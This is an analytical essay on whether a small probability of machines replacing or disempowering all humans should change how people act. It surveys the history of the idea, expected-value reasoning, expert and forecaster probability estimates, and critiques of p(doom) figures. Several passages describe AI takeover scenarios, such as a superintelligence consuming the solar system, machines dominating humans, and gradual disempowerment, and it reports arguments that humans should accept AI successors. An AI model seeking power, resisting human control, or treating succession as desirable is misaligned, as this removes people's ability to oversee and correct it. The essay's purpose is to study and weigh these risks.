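# Whether a Small Probability That Machines Replace All Humans Should Change How One Acts

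## What does it mean to say that machines will probably replace all humans?

The idea that machines could one day displace the human species dates from the nineteenth century. It first appeared in satire, and AI researchers and philosophers now discuss it too. Some of them think it likely and others very unlikely, but nobody has shown that it is certain or impossible. Deciding how to act on a probability of this kind draws on both the study of AI and decision theory, the study of how to choose when one does not know what will happen.

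Someone who believes there is a 5% chance that machines will displace humanity cannot decide from that number alone whether to change careers, support a ban on certain research, or stop paying into a pension, and neither can someone who puts the chance at 60%. The decision also depends on what "displace" covers and by what date, what the believer assumes people will build, how bad the outcome would be, and whether anything the believer could do would change the odds.

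### What would count as replacement

Full replacement means that machines take over every role and all the power that humans had, and no humans remain. Disempowerment means that humans survive, and may even prosper, but permanently lose control over their future. People already hand many decisions to machines, but Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep the right to take the decisions back and the institutions to do so. Under their definition, people are disempowered once no realistic way of restoring human influence remains.

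Showing that machines will end up in charge therefore doesn't show that no humans will be left. Humans live in very different conditions across the planet, and some might adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

Disempowerment needs no disaster. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe humans slowly losing influence over the main systems of society, without a sudden takeover and without any single transformative advance in AI. (The gradual route has assumptions of its own. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they share a premise of uninterrupted technical progress.)

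Machines could take over all paid work without people losing control, if people kept the vote, owned the machines and lived off the proceeds. Unemployment can lead to disempowerment, but a forecast of mass unemployment does not imply that it will. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which AI systems displace human labour, people can no longer afford what they need to survive, and they lose their autonomy.

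Humans might also choose to be succeeded by machines. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward), is the best-known living advocate of this view. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he presents AI as an inevitable next step in the development of the universe, which people should embrace with courage and pride. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also proposed that humans should not resist the rise of AI and suggested that AI agents may come to take their place as our "successors". A chosen succession could still end with no humans alive. That would be full replacement with some people's consent, but those people would be choosing for everyone.

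In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a borderline case in which humans upload themselves and become a type of AI system. They are willing to treat this as a kind of survival, but also cite the jurist Richard Posner's remark that people think of early hominids as extinct, not as having turned into us.

Cappelen and colleagues distinguish extinction, near-extinction (a drastic fall in population over thousands of years), loss of autonomy, and a loss of political control that still leaves people considerable freedom in their private lives. They count all of these except the loss of political control as existential risk, and they note that a stricter notion of doom will have a lower probability. Someone who puts the probability of doom at 60% and someone who puts it at 5% may therefore not disagree. Both could believe there is a 60% chance of disempowerment or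 worse, including a 5% chance of full replacement.

### How the claim arose

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, who later wrote the satirical novel *Erewhon*. The letter, later collected in *Canterbury Pieces*, treated machines as a new kingdom of life that humans were breeding by improving them. Butler asked what creature would succeed man as supreme on earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". His humans survive, though in present terms they are disempowered. They become to the machines what the horse and the dog are to man, but the machines treat them kindly, and they are probably better off for it, because machines would depend on humans to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce.

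It is unclear how seriously Butler meant this. In a letter to Charles Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he called the theory as he had worked it out in *Erewhon* "obviously absurd", and said he had wanted to show how easy it is to be plausible. An argument that machines will replace all humans can likewise be easy to follow without its conclusion being probable.

Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, seriously argued that machines will dominate humans. In *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997), written for a general academic readership, he reasoned that humans dominate animals that are stronger or faster because humans are more intelligent, and that machines will become more intelligent than humans. He concluded that humans should expect slavery, human farms and perhaps a life as pets. To the objection that people can always switch a machine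 off, he replied that they will depend on machines too much to dare, since a country that switched off its military systems during a war would lose.

Warwick stated the conclusion at three different strengths. In that article, he stated that the human reign "will come to an end". The Independent reported him as saying that machines *could* begin to take over by the end of the twenty-first century. In *Kevin Warwick*, he told his interviewer, Christopher, that something more intelligent and more powerful than humans would "most likely" be in the driving seat.

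Hugo de Garis, who directed an artificial-brain project in China, was less concerned with whether machines would take over than with whether people should let them, which he called the "species dominance" question. In *The Artilect War*, he predicts that humanity will split over whether to build "artilects", machines trillions of trillions of times more capable than a human brain. "Cosmists" will want to build them, "Cyborgs" will want to become them, and "Terrans" will want to prevent this because artilects might come to see humans as pests and wipe them out. He expects the dispute to end in a war that kills billions of people. He bases his claims about the machines' capacities on counts of bit operations per second, which show at most that the hardware could be fast. He acknowledges that someone must also make it intelligent.

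### Possible, probable, inevitable

Whitby and Oliver (2000) replied directly to Warwick and de Garis. They begin, in *The possibility of robot domination*, by granting that a takeover is possible. The policy scholar Perri 6 had argued that the idea is incoherent because machines would need judgement and a capacity for collective action to gain power, and could get these only by becoming full participants in human society. Whitby and Oliver find this argument strong, but not enough to show that a takeover is impossible.

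In *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, Whitby and Oliver reject the inference that robot domination is inevitable because it is possible. Warwick's argument requires intelligence to be enough for power, which they call plainly false, since the most intelligent people do not rule human societies and never have. It also requires machines to have a motive. Writers on the subject assume that machines able to dominate humans would want to, and Whitby and Oliver suspect that these writers are projecting human motives onto machines. Gaining power over people would take a great deal of effort, and it is unclear why a robot would make that effort.

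Andrew (1999) also raised the objection about power in *In the Mind of the Machine*, a sympathetic review of Warwick's book. Andrew complained that Warwick mostly equates intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes the conclusion nearly true by definition. Unlike Warwick, Andrew thought the fight would be between a breakaway faction of machines and humans who still had loyal machines on their side, which makes a takeover look rather less likely. Warwick's argument survives as the "second species" argument, and AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* lists further objections: elephants are far more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any clear sense, and human dominance may owe more to shared culture than to individual brains.

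These objections seriously weaken Warwick's argument as a proof, but they weaken its conclusion less. That professors do not govern countries is weak evidence about machines, because differences in intelligence among humans are small compared with the gap Warwick had in mind. A machine might also take over without wanting to dominate. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) imagines a superintelligence (an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) whose makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more cautiously that resources and continued operation can be useful for almost any goal, but that this does not mean every capable system will seek power. A motive to take over is therefore possible but not guaranteed, which is a reason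 to assign a probability between 0 and 1.

An outcome that isn't inevitable can still be probable enough to matter. Hardly anyone thinks a fire in their own house is likely, yet people buy smoke alarms. Whitby and Oliver would not object to this. In *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover* they warn against complacency, recommend failsafe mechanisms and human beings as final arbiters, and say that a takeover becomes more likely if people neglect such measures or let intelligent machines spread everywhere. They also think a takeover is improbable, but that forecast is as much about precautions as about machines, because they expressly set aside the question of technical probability and base their confidence largely on the belief that engineers, companies and governments will make the right choices.

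### Whether it would be a loss

Unlike the discussion so far, de Garis's Cosmists do not treat replacement as a disaster. They see artilects as the next step in evolution, close to gods, and consider human preoccupations petty in a universe with a trillion trillion stars. De Garis used to ask his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would wipe humanity out. The result usually fell between 60/40 in favor and 60/40 against. People who attend a talk on artilects are not a representative sample of the public, but the votes suggest that some people would accept the risk even after hearing it stated plainly.

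Bostrom's standard definition of an existential risk is one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. This leaves room for the disagreement, because machine successors might qualify as intelligent life from Earth. Whether full replacement is an existential catastrophe then depends on what the machines go on to do and whether that has any value. Each person who does the calculation therefore has to assume how large the loss would be, and whether it would be a loss at all, as well as how probable it is.

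### What kind of number it is

A 5% probability that machines will replace all humans is a credence, meaning a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. It is not a frequency, such as the share of houses that burn down in a year. An insurer can calculate that share from records of many houses, but there are no records of many planets that built superintelligence.

A credence can be reasonable even when the danger turns out never to have existed. Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb test. At the time there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Given what people knew then, though, there was a risk in the subjective sense, and Bostrom argues that decisions have to rest on the subjective sense because nobody has access to anything better at the moment of choosing. (Betting odds are the usual way to pin a credence down.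 They are not much use here, as he notes, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.)

Two Cold War remarks that Bostrom reports show how a credence differs from a claim of inevitability. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, reportedly said it was absolutely certain that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union at between one in three and even. The Soviet Union dissolved without such a war, so von Neumann was wrong if that was the war he meant. Kennedy's estimate may well have been right, since things with a one-in-three chance usually don't happen.

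A credence also needs a stated outcome and a deadline. Someone could consistently give full replacement a 1% chance within ten years, 10% within a century and 40% within a few thousand years, and each figure could be reported as "the chance that machines replace us". Cappelen and colleagues use a time frame of a few thousand years. The philosopher William MacAskill gives a better model of how to state the outcome, because he gives separate probabilities for different outcomes. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* quotes him as giving a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people intended) kills or disempowers everyone, and about an 8% chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future.

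### If anyone builds it

Some estimates apply only on the condition that someone builds superintelligence, and others apply outright. Suppose a person thinks that full replacement has a 20% chance if anyone builds superintelligence this century, that there is a 50% chance that anyone does, and that there is no danger of it otherwise. The overall probability is then

P(replacement) = P(replacement if built) × P(built) + P(replacement if not built) × P(not built)
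= 0.20 × 0.50 + 0 × 0.50 = 0.10.

The same person can truthfully say "20%" or "10%", depending on whether the question assumes that more capable systems are built. A listener who doesn't know which question was asked can misjudge the risk by a factor of two. The 10% figure also assumes that less capable systems pose no danger, but dropping that assumption changes little in this case. If they carried a 2% chance of the same outcome, the total would be 11%.

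The gap can be much larger. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* says they regard death as close to guaranteed if people build superintelligence, and therefore favour a global ban. A reader who put the conditional danger at 95% but expected a ban to hold, leaving only a 10% chance that anyone builds superintelligence, would arrive at 9.5% overall. That is almost the same figure as in the worked example, but it rests on very different assumptions. For this reader, avoiding the danger depends almost entirely on keeping the ban in place.

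Cappelen and colleagues split the question further by naming four ways in which humanity might survive: the science proves too hard, humanity bans the research, the machines' goals turn out to be compatible with human survival, or people manage to detect and disable the dangerous machines. Destruction requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of success given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. Multiplying is valid only because each probability is conditional on the earlier failures, so four separate guesses, each made as if the other safeguards were still working, could not be combined this way. Cappelen and colleagues also calculate how confident someone must be to keep the probability of destruction at or below 5%. Someone who is 80% sure that extremely powerful AI will never arrive must also be at least 75% sure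 that humanity would survive its arrival, since 20% × 25% is 5%.

### Expected value and the difference made

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that a future in which humans continue counts as 0 and full replacement counts as −1,000. With a 10% chance of replacement, the expected value of carrying on as before is 0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × (−1,000) = −100. A Cosmist who accepts the same 10% but values replacement at +200 gets +20. The two agree entirely about the probability and want opposite policies. (Some versions of the precautionary principle drop the multiplication and choose by the worst case instead.)

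The value of acting on the risk depends on the difference made, which is how much the act changes the probability of an outcome. If a safety programme lowers the chance of replacement from 10% to 9%, the difference made is one percentage point, and on the −1,000 valuation the programme is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. It would be worth the same if it lowered the chance from 60% to 59%. Bostrom likewise holds that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if its probability is substantial and if human action can make that probability significantly greater or smaller.

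So the person at 60% may have less reason to act than the person at 5%. If the person at 60% cannot lower the risk, the expected benefit of trying is zero. If the person at 5% has a job in which good work would lower the risk to 4.9%, the expected benefit of that work is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. The starting probability still limits the benefit, because nobody can take more than five percentage points off a 5% risk.

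Plans that only adapt to the future, by contrast, should depend on how probable replacement is, even if the planner cannot change that probability. Someone whose pension will pay 100 if there are still humans around to collect it, and nothing otherwise, should value it at 95 if the chance of full replacement before retirement is 5%, and at 40 if the chance is 60%.

The difference an act makes also depends on which part of the estimate it changes. The person in the earlier example thinks there is a 20% danger if anyone builds superintelligence and a 50% chance that anyone does, which makes the overall probability 10%. Research that cut the danger to 18% would lower the overall probability to 9%, and so would a treaty that cut the chance of anyone building superintelligence to 45%. But the treaty would also give up some chance of whatever good a safe superintelligence might have done, and a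 full calculation of expected value has to include that loss.

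## What probabilities have been given?

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It got 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

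AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The median answer was 10%, and the mean was 18.3% because some people gave answers close to 100%. Other researchers answered one of two variants of the question. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The political writer Richard Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%. The upper two fit those shares, and the lowest means that about a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1% or less.

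A year earlier, the median was 5% in the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The median then doubled, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share of respondents answering 10% or more passes one half. In 2023 that share was already between 41% and 51%, depending on the version of the question.

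### How wording moves the answers

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, sets out the three versions of the question in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The first covers future AI advances without a time limit, the second adds "within the next 100 years", and the third covers only catastrophes caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, and the 2023 medians were 5%, 5% and 10% respectively.

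Taken together, these answers are inconsistent. Failing to control AI is one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no one person's answers were inconsistent. The version that named a mechanism probably received higher answers because it made the disaster easier to picture.

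AI Impacts also asked every respondent how good or bad the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence would be, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Of the 2023 respondents, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. In the journal version of the study, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart therefore report a range of 38% to 51% "depending on how we asked".

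Forecasts of when machines will be able to do all this depend even more on wording. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 round, researchers expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they expected an even chance by 2098. According to the survey, it is unclear why the gap is so large.

The largest recorded wording effect comes from an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023). They gave some people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". As AI Impacts acknowledges, these people gave answers nearly a million times lower than people asked in the usual way. Grace doubts that this undermines her survey. She argues that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance but felt obliged to enter a whole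 number would enter 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. She also points out that researchers have observed the effect only once, and that people who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers than everyone else. Her argument is convincing about rounding but less so about anchoring, because an empty percentage box could pull answers up just as the lightning example could pull them down.

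Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some critics object to the question itself, because they think a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from harm AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. AI Impacts does ask about nearer harms, and researchers worry about them more. In the latest round, 83% thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

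### Forecasters, human and automatic

Most people who publish at AI conferences have no record as forecasters, so the Forecasting Research Institute brought experts together with superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate at predicting events a few months or years ahead. *Forecasting Existential Risks*, by Karger and colleagues, describes how 169 people gave probabilities for various disasters in 2022, explained their reasoning, argued in teams and had the chance to revise. The median AI expert ended with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster ended with 0.38%. For a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the median was 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters.

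(News reports sometimes give only half of this. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says that the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI "near 3 per cent", which is the experts' figure.)

After months of argument had hardly narrowed the gap, the institute tried a smaller and more intensive exchange, which Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were not spent eight weeks considering each other's arguments. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. If the groups had disagreed only because they didn't know each other's arguments, their estimates should have moved closer together.

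Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters known, is also part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which uses AI systems as forecasters. These estimate the chances of losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. The economics columnist Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times in September 2026, reports that they put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. Harford sees an advantage in including smaller losses, because people can observe them and they may reveal something about the larger risks.

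Some AI systems give higher figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to AI Impacts' question. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. These results don't contradict the Outlook's forecasts, which are about mass death by a fixed year, because AI Impacts' question had no deadline and included disempowerment. The models' estimates also aren't independent, since the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which may well include earlier rounds of AI Impacts' survey.

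### The dispute of September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at greater than 10%.

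Coxon's decade ends around 2030 and Hubinger's around 2036. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* soon confused the two deadlines. It quotes Hubinger correctly in the body, but the summary at the top refers to AI wiping out humanity "this decade".

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). He added that nobody knows how to estimate the probability. A month earlier, he had given CNN an estimate of 10% to 20%. In that interview, he also said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

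Other researchers gave higher probabilities. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of their statements with their conditions. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, gave no number this time. He said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

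Optimists replied that most predicted disasters, from overpopulation to the Y2K computer bug, never happened because people noticed the problems and fixed them. They also argued that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, which would give people a chance to stop it. Some cynics suspected a commercial motive for the warnings, since any resulting regulation could shut out smaller competitors. That motive is more plausible for a company's press release than for a warning from Coxon, who had just left the company.

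The disagreement also reached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called on 12 September for slower AI development. Long before, he had given a well-known estimate of 10% to 25% for a civilizational catastrophe, which need not mean extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes his description of the outcome as something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

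Yudkowsky and Soares decline to give a percentage in their book, and their conditional claim covers only superintelligence built with anything like present methods. Lists of p(doom) figures (personal probabilities that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster) nevertheless include Yudkowsky. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts him above 95% and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and the most prominent sceptic, below 0.01%. In 2026 LeCun said that any such figure is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is at 99.9% in that list and 99.99% in Scribner's article, a tenfold difference in the implied chance that humanity survives.

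### Which figures can be compared

The table groups the main estimates by outcome. It leaves out LeCun and Yampolskiy because their figures come from lists in which "doom" has no fixed meaning.

| Outcome | Who and when | Deadline | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | AI researchers, 2023 | none | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Same | AI researchers, December 2024 | none | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
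| Same | 241 language models, 2026 | none | median 10% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | median 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | 2100 | median 3% |
| Extinction | Hubinger, September 2026 | about 2036 | over 10% |
| Extinction | Hinton, September 2026 | about 2036 | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Extinction | Irving, 2026 | none | about 50% |
| Extinction | Williams, September 2026 | about 2029, if there is no regulation or slowdown | 70% |
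| Extinction | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | none, but only if someone builds superintelligence with present methods | near certain, no percentage |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | median about 2% |
| Same | AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | 2100 | median 12% |
| AI kills about a billion people | Automatic AI Risks Outlook, 2026 | 2030 | below 0.5% |
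| Same | Automatic AI Risks Outlook, 2026 | 2050 | below 5% |
| Catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" | Amodei | none | 10% to 25% |

Hubinger's and Hinton's figures can be compared directly because they refer to the same outcome by the same date. The two rounds of the AI Impacts survey can also be compared, although different people answered them. For most other pairs, we can tell only which event must be at least as probable as the other. An outcome is at least as probable by a later date as by an earlier one, and the death of a billion people is at least as probable as extinction, because extinction includes it.

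That is enough to show that some of these disagreements are real. Hubinger gives extinction more than 10% by 2036, so he must also give it more than 10% by 2100, which is more than three times the experts' 2022 median and more than 26 times the superforecasters'. He also contradicts the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which gives less than 5% to a much smaller disaster by 2050. Williams's figure can be compared too, even though it is conditional. If there is a 70% chance of extinction within three years without regulation or a slowdown, the overall chance can stay below 0.5% only if the chance of getting neither is below about 0.7% (0.005 ÷ 0.70), and hardly anyone is that confident that governments or companies will act.

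By contrast, the survey median of 10% and Hubinger's 10% are estimates of quite different things. A researcher could answer 10% to AI Impacts while thinking that nearly all of that probability is for disempowerment centuries from now. Grace concedes that she cannot tell how much of the probability her respondents meant for literal extinction, and mentions some evidence that it is a small part. People can easily lose this distinction when they cite the survey. Scher and colleagues, for example, write that many experts see around a 10% chance of AI "causing human extinction", and one of the sources they cite for this is the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose question also covered disempowerment.

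None of these people estimated the probability of full replacement itself. Extinction comes closest, but it also includes cases in which AI helps someone design a virus that kills everybody and no machines are left running the world. The survey question is broader still because it also counts disempowerment.

The highest probabilities in the news are sometimes for disasters much smaller than the replacement of all humans. In late 2025, a panel of 272 experts convened by researchers at MIT and elsewhere judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM, they defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a cyberattack could qualify through its financial losses alone.

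### Who answers

In its latest survey round, AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses. Of 1,489 respondents, 51% (about 760) put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. If the researchers who did not reply are less worried than those who did, the median for the whole field could be much lower than 10%. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) raised this objection to the 2023 round, which had a 15% response rate, arguing that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey.

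Grace has good evidence that activists did not produce the result in that round. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, AI Impacts paid people to take part, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. People who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to fill in a survey to warn others about it. However, this also means that many of the people behind the median had barely considered the question before.

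The samples are biased in both directions. In 2023 women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. The latest sample probably includes too few staff from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts collected addresses. The MIT panel also has few of them; *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists nine people from frontier AI companies and 102 from universities.

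Those who do speak from inside the companies are not a random sample either. Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI risk, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The series includes Irving's 50% and an estimate of at least 10% from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called his own number absurdly high. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits the sample is unrepresentative, because it approached people through its contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and safety teams were over-represented.

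Safety teams are a selected group, because people who think the danger is negligible have little reason to spend a career on reducing it. Nanda says he would leave if he did not believe his work lowered the risk. The teams' high estimates may come from knowing more or from having already been worried, and an average of their answers does not show which. Audiences at events on AI risk are also selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard University event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the AI Impacts question before the talks began. That is three times the mean of the AI researchers in 2023, although the different wording and the years between the surveys may explain part of the gap.

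Even in a small poll, academics' estimates can cover nearly the whole range of probabilities. In autumn 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of AI causing human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60% to 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and some declined to give a number, saying too little is known.

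## Can such a probability be trusted enough to act on?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think governments should not act on these numbers at all. They published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024 and reissued it in October 2026, when p(doom) was in the news and the latest estimates seemed to them no more rigorous than the earlier ones. In the preface to the reissue, they write that they don't suspect forecasters of trying to mislead, and that putting numbers on forecasts is usually good. (Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's other projects.) They object only to basing public policy on estimates of extinction risk, and allow that such estimates may help companies and other private decision makers.

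### The argument against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think we should ask for evidence from anyone who gives a probability of extinction from AI, just as a sensible person would before acting on a claim that there is an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. The forecaster can appeal only to past cases, a theory or personal judgement.

Insurers estimate risk from sets of similar past cases, which statisticians call reference classes. No reference class is uniquely correct, but two reasonable choices might change a driver's estimated risk by only 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can learn from these cases whether superintelligence is feasible or whether people could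 control it, which are the main uncertainties.

An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum shows how much an estimate can depend on what it is based on. *AI might kill everyone* puts the chance of doom at a few percent and says that a philosopher's estimate of 30% doesn't sound crazy. A commenter replied that a typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which suggests a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction in any ten years, and guessed that the figure for humans was even lower, at 1 in 10 million. Counting the people AI has killed so far would not help either. As the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the count would probably give a very low figure, but only for present AI systems, and people are worried about future ones.

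A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level machine would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain. That assumption is much less certain than anything in the asteroid calculation, and the resulting estimate has no bearing on whether people would lose control.

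That leaves judgement as the basis for the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and found the same speculation as in any conversation about superintelligence, such as that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. The estimates were correspondingly scattered. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at less than 0.12%. Officials then turn the numbers back into vague impressions. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose estimate is about a thousandth of hers.

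A good track record may not justify trusting a forecaster who cannot give reasons for a probability. Someone who predicts elections well may be no good at predicting extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that one cannot tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability of an event and another who does the same, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. Both are standard ways of grading forecasts.

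In the last step, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state must be able to justify the sacrifices it imposes to the people who make them, and shouldn't restrict anyone's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a state forbids companies to release AI models that anyone can download and run, for example, many people lose something they value. An official who can say only that some experts feel the risk is about 10% has not justified the ban to them.

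### How well the steps hold up

Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right about reference classes and theories, but their argument about track records is weaker. In their thought experiment, the two forecasters predict different sets of events and follow different rules for only one event in a hundred, so luck on the other events hides the difference. A forecaster who exaggerates small risks is easier to catch by looking only at the events to which they gave 1%. If 300 unrelated events each really had a 1% chance, the probability that none of them happened would be about 5% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Someone who keeps giving 1% to one-in-a-million events will therefore start to look unreliable after a few hundred such forecasts.

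This test has limits too. Detecting that someone assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to one-in-a-million events would take about 30,000 forecasts, more than anyone could make with care. And a person who passed the test on floods and coups might still be bad at forecasting superintelligence. A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stated probabilities at least let people see who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as the effect of AI on jobs, but they doubt that the skill extends to predicting extinction, and nobody has shown that it does.

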